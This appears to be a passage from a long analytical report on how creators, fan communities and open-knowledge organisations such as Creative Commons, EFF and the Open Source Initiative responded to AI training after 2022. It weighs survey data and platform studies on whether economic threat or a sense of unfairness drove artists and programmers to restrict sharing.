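The time between the surveys probably made some difference. By late 2025, 54 percent of the professionals believed that AI had reduced their income, and a third reported shorter deadlines. But only a survey that asked similar people the same questions in both years could separate the effect of time from the effect of how respondents were recruited. The 99 percent figure is best read as the view of a large, well-connected group of working illustrators and designers. The 2023 survey covers a wider range of artists, though it isn't a random sample either.

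### Whether artists reversed a norm

Most of what artists demanded after 2022 extends their earlier customs about credit and sales. When Lovato and colleagues asked artists about fair payment for training, the most popular answer in the full sample, chosen by 23 percent, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Creative Commons had offered almost exactly that condition since 2002. Another 18 percent would have donated their work. Lovato and colleagues summarise the answers by saying that half of the artists needed no compensation but cared who profited. This overstates how many cared, because the half includes the willing donors, and only about 29 percent chose an answer that ruled out profit by others.

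Some artists already believed that using their work required permission, and they objected to generative AI when they learned that companies hadn't asked. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about trying Midjourney during testing and stopping after learning that the company had used art without permission. A participant in the Glaze survey said they would have "no problem" with AI if companies asked artists and paid them.

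Artists' views on style are harder to fit into this account. Art students learn by imitation, and online communities that punished tracing usually tolerated imitating another artist's style. Yet 41 percent of participants in a survey by Lovato and colleagues agreed that they should own AI pictures made recognisably in their own style. The trade dress claim against Midjourney reflects a similar view. If artists would apply that rule to human imitators, they have adopted a new restriction. They may mean it only for machines, which can produce thousands of imitations in an afternoon, but Lovato and colleagues didn't ask about human imitators.

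Artists are also making less of their work available online, mostly reluctantly. Of the artists in the Glaze survey who posted online, 53 percent had removed or reduced their work there or expected to, and over half of those thought this would significantly affect their careers. No survey measured the same artists' views on reuse before 2022, so the argument that they extended an existing norm rests on what is known of their earlier customs.

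### Fans who borrow and object to borrowing

Fan writers had relied for years on the same fair use argument that AI companies now make. The Archive of Our Own (AO3) hosts millions of stories about other people's characters, free to read and without ads. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the non-profit that runs it, defends the stories as fair use because they turn the originals into something new.

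In 2023 fans noticed that Sudowrite, a commercial writing assistant that used OpenAI's models, could reproduce the conventions of the "omegaverse", a genre of erotic fan fiction with its own invented biology. Since the genre hardly exists outside fan sites, they inferred that the models had been trained on their stories. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, had already asked Common Crawl in December 2022 not to scrape the site. It advised worried writers to restrict their stories to readers with accounts. Many did, which also shut out ordinary readers without accounts. OTW did not ban stories written with AI.

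In spring 2025, someone uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million works from Archive of Our Own (AO3) to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs AO3, sent a DMCA takedown notice, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. OTW had long defended fans against such notices. These positions are consistent because a story that reworks a character differs from a file that reproduces millions of stories whole. The two cases become more alike when a company trains a model on the file and argues, as fans do, that the result is transformative.

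Fan artists who sell their work have a weaker case for demanding consent. At many conventions they sell prints of film and game characters in the "artist alley", usually without a licence. A digital artist told Jiang and colleagues that most conventions now ban AI from these areas. Unlicensed sellers can't consistently argue that nobody may use a creator's work without asking, because they use studios' characters without permission. They can still argue that borrowers should name their source, redraw instead of trace, and avoid taking the original maker's customers. Those were the fan community's rules before AI, and someone who uses a generator to imitate a living illustrator can break all of them.

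Those rules have little force in court, however. Fan artists depend on fair use and on studios' tolerance, so a ruling that narrows fair use to stop AI training could also weaken their defence. A broad right to control a style would be worse for them, since fan art often imitates the original's style.

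## Where the organisations that defended openness now stand

Fan artists depend on fair use, which a small group of non-profits had spent decades defending. After 2022 these organisations had to decide whether to extend that defence to AI companies. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick recalls an activist asking whether AI had made him reverse his position on openness and copyright. The question puzzled him until he noticed how many people who had fought for an open internet were welcoming new restrictions on it. The organisations' responses were more mixed, and Creative Commons changed its position the most.

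### Creative Commons moves beyond copyright

Creative Commons at first agreed with AI companies about whether training is fair use. Its February 2023 blog post, *Fair Use*, argued that training an image generator should qualify. The post relied on the Google Books case, in which a court let Google copy whole books to build a searchable database because Google was using them as data. It argued that Stable Diffusion likewise uses pictures only as data about how words relate to images. The post conceded that generated pictures might compete with the originals, but held that training took place in a separate market. Judge Chhabria later warned about a flood of competing books, the kind of harm this argument set aside. The post also stated that the models do not reproduce their training images, though they sometimes do.

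Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (August 2023) explained that the organisation's licences can't forbid anything copyright law already allows, so even a non-commercial licence can't stop training that is fair use. Later that year, Creative Commons told the US Copyright Office that AI training "generally constitutes fair use" (*CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*).

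In June 2025, Creative Commons' *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) announced a way for people to keep sharing their work while asking AI developers for something in return. The draft options included credit, money or help for a work's creators, and support for the wider community that produced it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another option that would allow only open-source AI models to use a file. The signals would state an expectation without creating a legal duty. A week after the launch, Creative Commons' *Why CC Signals* (2025) described the goal as a path "between a free-for-all and an internet of paywalls", and added that copyright would not and should not provide that path.

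Many supporters replied that AI companies could ignore the signals. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026), published in April, accepted the criticism and concluded that conditional access is sometimes better than no access. One of the organisation's lawyers had already made a broader argument in a February talk, *How to Keep the Internet Human*. The lawyer said the open movement was right to insist that nobody should own facts and ideas, but wrong to infer that no rules should govern their use, because people who share in public can still reasonably expect limits. The lawyer proposed asking whether each limit concentrates power further or spreads it, to keep the limits from multiplying.

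By November 2026, CC Signals had become a standard contract. *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) explains that an organisation could use it when offering bulk access to a collection, for example as a dataset download. Creative Commons worked on the contract in Chicago with possible early adopters, including the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum, and plans to release a test version in early 2027.

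A contract binds only the parties who agree to it. Suppose a museum supplies a million scans to a developer that promises to credit the museum and help pay for its servers. The museum can sue if the developer breaks that promise, but a competitor that scrapes the same scans from the museum's public pages has promised nothing. The museum can encourage companies to sign by offering a faster and more complete copy than they would get by scraping. If that isn't enough, it would have to restrict the public pages too, which Creative Commons is trying to prevent.

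Attribution is another difficulty. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) said in May that attribution must be a requirement, and blamed its absence on developers' design choices. The November update accepts that an answer from a current language model generally can't be traced to a particular training source. Systems that look up documents before answering can cite them, so requiring attribution is more realistic for those systems.

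Creative Commons has barely changed its advice about the licences themselves. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026) still recommends choosing the most flexible licence that suits the user. The reason given in *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) is that stricter licences get in the way of human users and do little to prevent AI use. By contrast, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, recommends a licence that forbids both commercial use and changes, according to the May post.

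### Extractive and defensive enclosure

On October 28, 2026, Creative Commons published *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* with Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for an open internet. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write that creators and publishers used to put material on the web, and platforms gave them credit and visitors in return. They think AI companies have broken this bargain, and they divide the damage into two kinds of enclosure, a word that originally described landowners fencing off fields that villagers had shared.

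Extractive enclosure is their term for dominant technology companies treating shared human knowledge as free raw material. The companies collect it even where site owners object, sign exclusive deals for the best sources, sue rivals that scrape them, and lobby against laws that would make them disclose their training data. Defensive enclosure is when rights holders impose restrictions and demands because they feel exploited, for example by blocking crawlers, suing or tightening licences. Creative Commons had already sorted these defences into legal, technical and financial ones in May, and warned that each also hurts people who have nothing to do with AI companies. For instance, X's high price for its data shut out researchers.

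The distinction is useful because the same publisher can be on both sides of it. A newspaper that blocks every crawler is defending itself, but if it then sells OpenAI exclusive access, it helps OpenAI keep competitors out. Macpherson and Tumadóttir expect large developers and rights holders to benefit from such arrangements while everybody else loses access.

"Extractive enclosure" describes exclusive deals better than scraping. Villagers couldn't graze animals on a field once it was fenced, but anyone can still read Wikipedia after a company has copied it. Scraping closes off knowledge only if it overloads the source or leads its owners to put up barriers.

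Public Knowledge still wants to preserve fair use. But in this article, its representative and Tumadóttir, the chief executive of Creative Commons, say that policymakers should compel developers and rights holders to change course where necessary.

### EFF still defends scraping

EFF's position on automated access has hardly changed since the hiQ case. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, June 17, 2026) calls access to public information by automated tools a central value of an open internet and gives examples much like those in the hiQ case. It accuses some companies of trying to write their business models into the IETF's technical standards. In the copy that Techdirt republished, Noble also acknowledges that AI bots can take sites offline and that some owners can't afford to upgrade their systems.

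A month later, *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) opposed bills aimed at crawlers that don't identify themselves. A reporter using a crawler to check whether a shop charges some customers more has a good reason not to identify it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, by contrast, list masking a crawler's origin among AI companies' abuses. Both descriptions can be accurate, because reporters and AI companies can both send anonymous requests, and a server can't tell from the request which of them sent it.

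EFF and Creative Commons also disagree about the IETF's work on AI preferences. Creative Commons supports narrow opt-outs and has proposed additions to protect libraries, archives and non-profit research. It fears that site owners without a precise way to refuse AI training will block everyone. EFF worries that new standards will make it normal to restrict public pages. The heavy blocking of Common Crawl, which serves researchers as well as AI developers, shows that Creative Commons' fear is justified. It also suggests that many publishers will accept harm to researchers in order to stop AI companies, which gives EFF reason to doubt that they would use a more precise tool carefully.

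### White on the exhaustion of free projects

In March 2025, the writer and Wikipedia editor Molly White offered a different account of what the open movement should fear. *Wait, not like that* describes people who give their work away and then dislike how it is used. A Wikipedia editor finds an article for sale as an e-book, or a photographer finds a wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens. The licence permitted both uses. White argues that no licence can rule out every such surprise and still keep the work free. She says authors who put up paywalls or tests for human visitors mostly shut out the readers they had hoped to reach.

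White does not consider reuse by AI harmful in itself. It hardly matters whether a child learns how compound interest works by reading a Wikipedia article or by hearing the article's explanation from ChatGPT. The danger is that AI companies will exhaust the projects they draw on. Their crawlers raise Wikipedia's costs, while their chatbots answer people without sending them to the site, where some would have become editors or donors. If this continues, the free source will decline and a few companies will control access to the information it contained.

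White's essay gives stronger evidence of rising costs than of a loss of volunteers. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) reports that human page views of Wikipedia have fallen, which fits White's prediction. Neither source measures how many editors or donations Wikipedia has lost to chatbots.

White recommends that AI companies pay for heavy use, and points to Wikimedia Enterprise, through which the Wikimedia Foundation sells fast, structured data feeds. Customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to the Authors Alliance. They pay for the service itself, because Wikipedia's licence already allows commercial reuse, and everyone else can still read and copy the articles for free. The foundation launched Enterprise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the product is not evidence that AI changed the foundation's beliefs. The foundation's interest in a contract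 with conditions on bulk access may be a bigger step.

White doubts that polite requests will work. She once published a site about cryptocurrency failures under a free licence, with a separate note asking people not to reuse it in crypto projects, and knew she could not enforce the note. She would rather contributors bargain collectively with AI companies for money, credit and reinvestment in free projects.

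### Doctorow on labour rights

Cory Doctorow also prefers bargaining to wider copyright, but his main concern is people who sell creative work for a living. In *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, an essay from February 2023, he argued that a new right to refuse training would soon end up with employers. A few publishers, studios and record companies dominate the markets in which artists sell their work. Their standard contracts could require artists to hand over the new right, and artists who needed the job would sign. A studio could then train a model on an illustrator's pictures and hire fewer illustrators. Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin had earlier compared giving creative workers more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take.

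Doctorow points instead to the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI. He also wants works made entirely by AI to remain outside copyright, as the US Copyright Office has held, since studios that can't own a model's output have a reason to keep paying people.

This argument applies well to Karla Ortiz's colleagues in film and games, where the studio usually owns the work already. It is less useful to illustrators who draw commissions for individual fans. They have no employer to strike against, and they may violate US antitrust law if they agree on prices with one another. Doctorow's remedy would require new labour laws for them. Requiring consent for training might help these artists more, because many still own the copyright in their pictures.

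### The split over open access

Scholars who support open access want research to be free to read, usually under a licence that also permits reuse. In June 2024, Martin Eve, a professor at Birkbeck, University of London, predicted that AI would turn many of them against open licences. He was responding to the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had called material on the open web "freeware". Eve thought Wikipedia's share-alike licence strongly suggested that models trained on Wikipedia should carry the same terms, though he accepted fair use might override this. He feared that academics would retreat to strong copyright, leaving AI developers to train on worse material and the public to pay for the best research.

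Some publishers had a financial reason to welcome stricter control. Taylor & Francis expected to make $75 million in a year, and Wiley $44 million, from licensing academic work to AI companies, according to Waibel and Hansen's *AI and the struggle for control over research*. In the US, by contrast, the Library Copyright Alliance has held since 2023 that training AI on copyrighted works is generally fair use, according to *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook*.

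In March 2026, Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance criticised libraries and archives that want to decide what AI developers may do with their collections. His main example was a University of Virginia protocol that denies AI systems access unless they can cite their sources. The protocol also includes a "Right to Stop", under which an archive could demand that a developer destroy a model. Hansen argued that the available methods only estimate how much a document influenced a model's answer, so requiring exact attribution amounts to a ban. He added that libraries don't turn away students who cite badly, and leave misconduct to teachers and editors.

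Hansen accepts limits on how fast anyone may download, because they keep the servers running for everyone. He also accepts restrictions on particular records that could endanger living people. He rejects conditions based on the reader's technology or purpose. If a library hopes to charge AI companies for its collection, he argues, it has an incentive to stop offering it freely to anyone. This is a serious objection to the contract Creative Commons is developing, even though both organisations admire Wikimedia Enterprise.

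Alison Mudditt, who runs the open-access publisher PLOS, agreed with much of Hansen's argument. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, she recalled feeling relieved that PLOS papers were in AI training data, because she would rather models were trained on peer-reviewed science than on unvetted pages. She thinks the licences exist to allow such reuse. She worries more about accuracy. If a journal retracts a paper after a model has trained on it, the correction doesn't automatically reach the model. PLOS therefore wants to publish version histories and retraction notices in machine-readable form.

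PLOS can hold this view more easily than a publisher that depends on subscriptions, because authors and their institutions largely pay for publication in advance. But Mudditt shares Creative Commons' complaint that most AI systems omit the credit that the licences require.

### Whether an open model needs open data

Programmers were meanwhile arguing about what AI companies must share to call a model open. The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system, and to release the weights and the code for training and running it. Developers must also describe the training data well enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but they can keep the data itself private.

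The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, set a stricter standard the same month. It said a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data and the scripts that process the data also give users the four freedoms to run, study, change and share them. The FSF recognised that a hospital may have good moral reasons to keep patients' records private. It would still call a model trained on those records non-free, though using the model might be excusable.

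The two organisations disagree about what counts as a model's source code. The GPL defines source as the preferred form for making changes. People who adapt a finished model usually adjust its weights with a little extra training, which doesn't require the original data, so the weights look like the source. But someone who wants to find out why the model is biased, or rebuild it without certain material, needs that data, so to them the weights look more like a compiled program.

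Volunteers' and companies' views on whether an open model must include its training data tend to reflect the work they do. Debian's volunteers expect to be able to rebuild the software they distribute and pass on everything needed to do so. In 2025 they debated a resolution that would have classed models without their training data as non-free, but its proposer withdrew it before a vote. Companies that publish open weights mainly want other people to use and adapt their models, and disclosing the data could help competitors and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025 but kept the training data private. Meta called its Llama models open source even though their licence restricted some users, including very large companies, and it rejected the Open Source Initiative's new definition of open-source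 AI. The Initiative's older rules would have disqualified Llama because of those restrictions, whatever Meta disclosed about the data.

A demand for open data can also conflict with the artists' demand for consent. A company that published every picture it had trained on would satisfy a programmer who wanted to rebuild the model, but it would be redistributing the pictures without permission. The Organization for Transformative Works objected to the same kind of sharing on Hugging Face. A developer could meet both demands by using only public-domain works and works whose authors had agreed to redistribution, but would then have much less material to train on.

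### Which organisations changed their principles

| Organisation | Position by late 2026 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons | Keep its licences, but add contracts that set conditions on bulk AI use | Principle |
| Public Knowledge | Preserve fair use, and make AI companies support shared knowledge | Emphasis |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Free content, with paid services for heavy users | Emphasis |
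| PLOS | Free reuse, with better signals about reliability | Emphasis |
| EFF | Defend automated access to public pages | Neither |
| Authors Alliance | Defend fair use and oppose conditions based on purpose | Neither |
| Free Software Foundation | Users need everything required to study and change a system | Neither |
| Open Source Initiative | Models can be open without releasing their data | Disputed |

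The Open Source Initiative is hard to classify because its older definition was written before training data was an issue. The organisation says it has applied the same freedoms to AI systems, while its critics say it has dropped the requirement to share the source.

Creative Commons would contest its place in the table. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), Tumadóttir writes that its approach to AI has evolved while its principles have not. The organisation's response to a similar dispute in 2019 is consistent with her claim. When the public learned that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from Creative Commons-licensed photographs on Flickr, the organisation said that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. It still warns that expanding copyright to control AI training could stifle access to knowledge.

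But Creative Commons deliberately designed its licences not to restrict anything copyright law allows, and it still doesn't let people call a work CC-licensed if they add such restrictions. The new contract is meant to set conditions on uses that copyright may not cover, which Creative Commons called "a real paradigm shift for CC" in its May announcement. Creative Commons' *Sharing in the Age of AI* goes further, calling for a new definition of "open" and opposing the use of open data by AI companies that fail to reduce their environmental damage. Creative Commons had always let individual authors attach conditions to their work, but it had not previously asked the whole movement to judge a reuse by the conduct of the company behind it.

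## Economic threat as a cause

Creative Commons and EFF published reasons for their positions on AI. Most photographers, illustrators and programmers did not, so researchers have had to infer their motives from what they posted and when they stopped posting. One explanation is that generative AI threatened their income. If so, those with the most income at risk should have reacted first and most strongly, and their reaction should have grown as the threat became clearer. People who earn nothing from their work should have reacted little, and people who gain from AI should have welcomed it.

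### The photographers in Unsplash's dataset

The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a stock photography site whose contributors let others use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset that companies could use to develop commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon et al., 2024) compares contributors who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not.

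The researchers needed the comparison group because people drift away from any website, and because the pandemic was disrupting photographers' work that summer. If monthly uploads fell from ten pictures to nine in the comparison group and from ten to five in the affected group, the estimated effect of the release would be a loss of four pictures a month, not five. This method assumes that uploads would have changed by the same amount in both groups if Unsplash had released nothing. The groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works.

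Affected contributors left Unsplash at a higher rate than the comparison group and uploaded about 40 percent fewer new pictures a month on average. Professionals, more successful photographers and those with more pictures in the dataset reacted most. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out. These findings fit the economic explanation. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that rules out AI training, though they could have joined for the money, the protection or both.

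Other results fit the economic explanation less well. The reaction began in 2020, two years before most people had seen an image generator that could compete with a photographer. Peukert and colleagues also found that amateurs cut their uploads, though by less. Activity on Instagram did not change significantly, so the photographers had not given up photography or moved their pictures there. A photographer who feared imitation by AI had reason to hold pictures back from Instagram too. But Instagram may bring in clients, whereas Unsplash gives the pictures away, so one worried about money might well cut back on Unsplash first.

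Unsplash did not choose the 25,000 pictures at random, which could distort the estimate. If it favoured photographers at the height of their activity, some would have slowed down anyway. Professionals might also have returned to paid work as lockdowns ended, leaving less time for a free site. The two groups behaved similarly before the release, which makes such explanations less likely but can't rule out differences that emerged later. The stronger reaction among people with more pictures in the dataset is ambiguous for the same reason, since prolific photographers had more pictures to include. The measured gap could also be too small, because photographers in the comparison group might have read about the release and held back their own work in case they were next.

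The researchers never asked the photographers why they had cut back. Their data show that people who had accepted free reuse contributed less after one particular reuse, but not whether those people now objected to reuse in general.

### Illustrators on DeviantArt and Lofter

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and by default made its users' pictures available for AI training. It reversed the default after two days of protest. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed nearly 5,000 artists who did not use AI and whose work DeviantArt had featured before 2021. Of these, 4,388 made digital art, which an image generator can imitate. The other 559, who made physical objects such as jewellery and dolls, were the comparison group.

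After DreamUp's launch, digital artists published 21 percent fewer works a month than expected from the trend among craft artists, with a statistical margin of about 6 to 34 percent. Lin also used a simpler method and estimated a 12 percent drop, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Lin had good reason to prefer the first method, since most artists posted nothing in most months. The data leave out anyone who deleted their account before Lin collected the data, so the true reaction may have been larger.

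DeviantArt launched DreamUp less than three months after Stable Diffusion came out, and digital artists were more exposed to both than craft artists such as jewellers. But 1,467 of the artists also had professional or business accounts on Instagram, and the digital artists' output there hardly changed compared with the craft artists'. A general fear of image generators would probably have reduced their posting on both sites, so they seem to have been reacting to DeviantArt's own conduct.

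Lin also checked for signs of economic damage and found few. Views and downloads per picture did not fall measurably, so AI pictures were apparently not taking the artists' audience. Prices also did not change significantly among the 252 artists in the sample who sold high-resolution downloads. Lin suggests that the artists' fear of future losses may still have been one motive, alongside frustration at having their ideas stolen.

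Lin found no statistically significant difference between more and less popular digital artists in how much they cut their output. If fear of lost income was the main motive, the most popular should have cut it most. Lin sorted the artists into three groups by downloads of their earlier works, and output fell by about 21 percent in the top group, 27 percent in the middle group and 16 percent in the bottom group. Artists did not hold back their best pictures either. Popularity is an imperfect measure of income, but on Unsplash the more successful photographers had clearly reacted more strongly.

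About 11 percent of the artists in the same sample had begun using AI, and they published 55 to 60 percent more after DreamUp's launch. This fits the economic explanation, since people who gained from the technology did not withdraw, but part of the increase came from AI's ability to make pictures in seconds.

Lofter, a Chinese art platform, introduced its own image generator in March 2023. Huang, Fu and Ghose, whose study Lin summarises, found that artists published 40 to 50 percent fewer works afterwards. Prolific artists and those with accounts on several platforms cut back more than others. Lofter then removed the generator, but the artists did not return to their old rate. Many other image generators were still available, so artists who feared competition had no reason to publish more again. They may also have stopped trusting Lofter.

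On the Japanese illustration site Pixiv, by contrast, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that established artists sustained their earlier output while users uploaded large numbers of AI pictures. These artists, whose accounts were at least five years old, numbered about 23,000 a month, a third of all active creators. The study had no comparison group, so they might have posted more without AI. Still, the contrast with DeviantArt and Lofter suggests that competition from AI pictures matters less to artists than the conduct of the site they post on.

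*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found signs that senior artists were uploading less and junior artists more, in a sample of 250 ArtStation and DeviantArt artists with more than 2,000 followers. The study attributes the seniors' decline first to the boom in NFTs, tradable crypto tokens linked to digital pictures, and then to fear of AI. It didn't rule out other causes, and artists with long careers may also post less because they already have work coming in.

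### What the drop in Stack Overflow questions measures

Programmers also reduced their public contributions, but for a different reason. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to the chatbot (cited in Koren, Békés et al., 2026, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*).

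When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the question and answer never become public, but the programmer isn't withholding them in protest. This decline in public questions and answers is therefore much weaker evidence of a change in beliefs than the revolt over Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI. It does show that AI can take away a project's audience even when users still like the project.

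### How vibe coding could reduce the supply of free software

Koren and colleagues, a group of economists, built a mathematical model of that loss of audience in January 2026. They start from the observation that people who give software away often earn something from its users indirectly. A user may read the documentation and then hire the author as a consultant, buy a paid add-on, or remember the author's name when a job opens up. When an AI agent chooses and installs the package, the agent's user may not know which package it was.

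Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue close to 80 percent.

In the model, a developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be. Then the developer decides whether to release it, which has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and maintenance. Releasing it is worthwhile if the number of users times the reward per user exceeds that cost, so only programs above a certain quality come out. Each user picks a package and either works with it directly or goes through an AI agent. The share of users who go through AI is

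v = aˢ / (1 + aˢ)

where a is the productivity of working through AI compared with working directly, and s measures how readily people switch. If the two are equally productive, half the users choose AI. With s at 3, one of the values the economists use, a one-third advantage for AI raises the share to 70 percent.

AI then has two opposite effects. It makes existing packages easier to build on, so new software costs less to develop. But it also cuts the developer's reward, which the economists assume is proportional to direct use:

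reward per user = r × (1 − v)

where r is the reward before AI. At 70 percent AI use, development costs fall by about 12 percent and the reward falls by 70 percent. The saving is small because, in the model, existing software accounts for only a third of what goes into new software, and human labour for the rest.

The table applies the model's formulas to that case, using the economists' preferred values. The first column covers a period when only developers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly.

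| | Only developers use AI | 70% of all use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs built | +16% | −74% |
| Programs released | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of released programs | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, users end up worse off because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though AI makes each remaining package about 50 percent more useful.

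The result depends mainly on the assumption that only direct users reward a developer. Koren and colleagues calculate that developers would keep building as many programs as before only if one of two conditions held. Either people who use a package through AI would have to contribute at least 84 percent as much as direct users do, or at least 84 percent of developers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as company contracts and grants. The economists think such funding falls well short of that level in many parts of open source, but they have no direct measure of its share. They cite a market report in which large enterprises account for over 69 percent of spending on open-source services, and a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. Neither figure measures how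 much of a typical maintainer's reward depends on people reading the documentation.

The model also assumes that the cost of releasing a program stays fixed. In its formulas, the number of released programs is proportional to the reward per user divided by that cost. If AI cut the cost by 70 percent by writing documentation and helping with maintenance, developers would release as many programs as before. But AI also multiplied the reports that curl's maintainers had to read, so it could raise the cost instead.

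Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion by assuming different motives. In Gans's model, people contribute because they want a public good to exist, though each is tempted to leave the work to others. Because an AI system trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, people have more reason to supply the kinds that take more effort, and overall quality rises. People who answer questions to build a good archive might behave this way, while those who do it to attract clients might behave as Koren and colleagues predict. Neither model shows which kind is more common.

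Even if Koren and colleagues' model is right, it explains why maintainers would release less free software, but not why their beliefs would change. A maintainer who can no longer afford to release free software may still fully support the norm of reuse. Koren and colleagues want AI companies to share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as music streaming services do with musicians. That would address the lost income without restricting access to the code.

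### People who gain from AI and people with nothing to lose

Economic interest explains companies' behavior well. News outlets, which lose visitors to AI answers, block GPTBot far more often than software startups, which want chatbots to recommend their products. Cal.com cited security concerns when it closed its source code, but it also had commercial reasons to do so.

Economic threat explains programmers' reactions less well. In field experiments that Koren and colleagues cite, coding assistants raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent, so programmers should have been among the most welcoming groups. Many were, but some who acknowledged the benefits still imposed restrictions. SourceHut did so mainly because of climate damage, and turning projects away is unlikely to protect a hosting company's income.

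Curl's maintainers, who also benefited from AI, paused vulnerability reports to protect their time. If time counts as an economic stake, economic threat can explain curl's pause and many of the new limits on pull requests. But the explanation then no longer supports its most testable prediction, that professionals will react more than amateurs, because unpaid maintainers can lose time too. It also no longer explains objections to training itself, since training on a copy of curl's source code takes none of its maintainers' time.

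The timing also fits the economic explanation poorly. The Software Freedom Conservancy told developers to leave GitHub over Copilot in June 2022, months before ChatGPT and well before AI agents could do a day's programming. As the tools improved and the threat to programmers' jobs grew, the Conservancy became more welcoming. One organisation can't represent a profession, but if economic threat were the cause, the Conservancy should have become less welcoming.

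The actions of people with no income at stake are even harder to explain by economic threat. Most of the fan writers who restricted their stories on Archive of Our Own to registered readers could not safely have sold them, because other people own the characters. They might have feared losing readers' attention to machine-written stories, but hiding a story from people without accounts gives up some readers immediately and does nothing about copies that AI companies already have.

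Some artists told Lovato and colleagues that they didn't need to profit from AI training as long as for-profit companies didn't either. Fear of lost income can't explain why these artists would turn down money.

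## Fairness as a cause, and the charge of inconsistency

An artist who would turn down payment may still feel wronged when a company uses their work. If a sense of unfairness changed people's attitudes, those with no income at stake should object too. People should also object less when the terms improve, even if AI competes with them as much as before. The photographers who reduced their activity on Unsplash after accepting free reuse for years may have felt wronged in this way, but nobody asked them whether they did.

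People who call AI training unfair make at least three complaints, and fixing one can leave the others unresolved. Some complain that nobody asked their permission, which a company could fix by asking and accepting refusals, without paying anyone. Some complain that they got no credit or payment. A levy on AI companies could pay them without anyone's permission. Others object that a company made a private profit from a shared pool of work. They might not have this complaint if a charity had trained the model and released it to everyone, even without permission or payment.

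Campaigners usually demand "consent, credit and compensation", a slogan that doesn't mention private gain. According to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), Monica Boța-Moisin coined it in 2017, before the dispute over generative AI, to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property.

### What creators would accept

Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers, recruited through personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The interviews show people's reasons, though twenty are too few to show how common a view is. Almost all participants wanted companies to ask before training on their work, and all wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary was enough payment, unless the company kept using their work after they left. The few who didn't need companies to ask said their employer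 already owned what they made.

They disagreed about credit. Some wanted recognition, but one writer thought nobody would know her name anyway, and some employees thought the credit belonged to the company. Others did not want their names attached to pictures or text they couldn't control. A product designer in France said he would be "really pissed" if a far-right group generated images from his work. Authors used to be credited for work they had finished, but a credit on a model's output would put their names on something they had never seen.

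The same designer did not mind a company training AI on the designs he made at work, but he would never want anyone to profit from his personal projects. If his motive were simply economic, we would expect the opposite, since his job depends on his work designs. Fairness explains the difference more easily, because he had sold his work designs but not his personal projects. But for a software engineer in the study, consent was partly a way to protect his income. He was comfortable with training only because the tools were still weak, and said he would be more reluctant if they threatened his job prospects.

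The survey by Lovato and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many artists hold each view. The table groups the answers to the survey's question about fair terms for training.

| Fair terms for training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A fee or a share of profits | 37% |
| No payment, as long as companies (or anyone else) don't profit either | 29% |
| Donating the work, or no need to profit | 22% |
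| Not comfortable with any of the options | 9% |
| A tax on those who profit, or another answer | 3% |

The 9 percent come closest to a count of artists who would refuse at any price, though some of them may have wanted a kind of payment that wasn't listed. Artists who would donate their work may still object to companies taking it without asking, since donors normally decide whether to give.

Only about 1 percent chose the tax, which could pay artists without requiring anyone's permission. NAVA, which represents visual artists in Australia, reports in *Artists call for consent and compensation in AI training* that 73 percent of more than 890 visual artists supported a compensation scheme. The two results are compatible because people can support a scheme that isn't their first choice.

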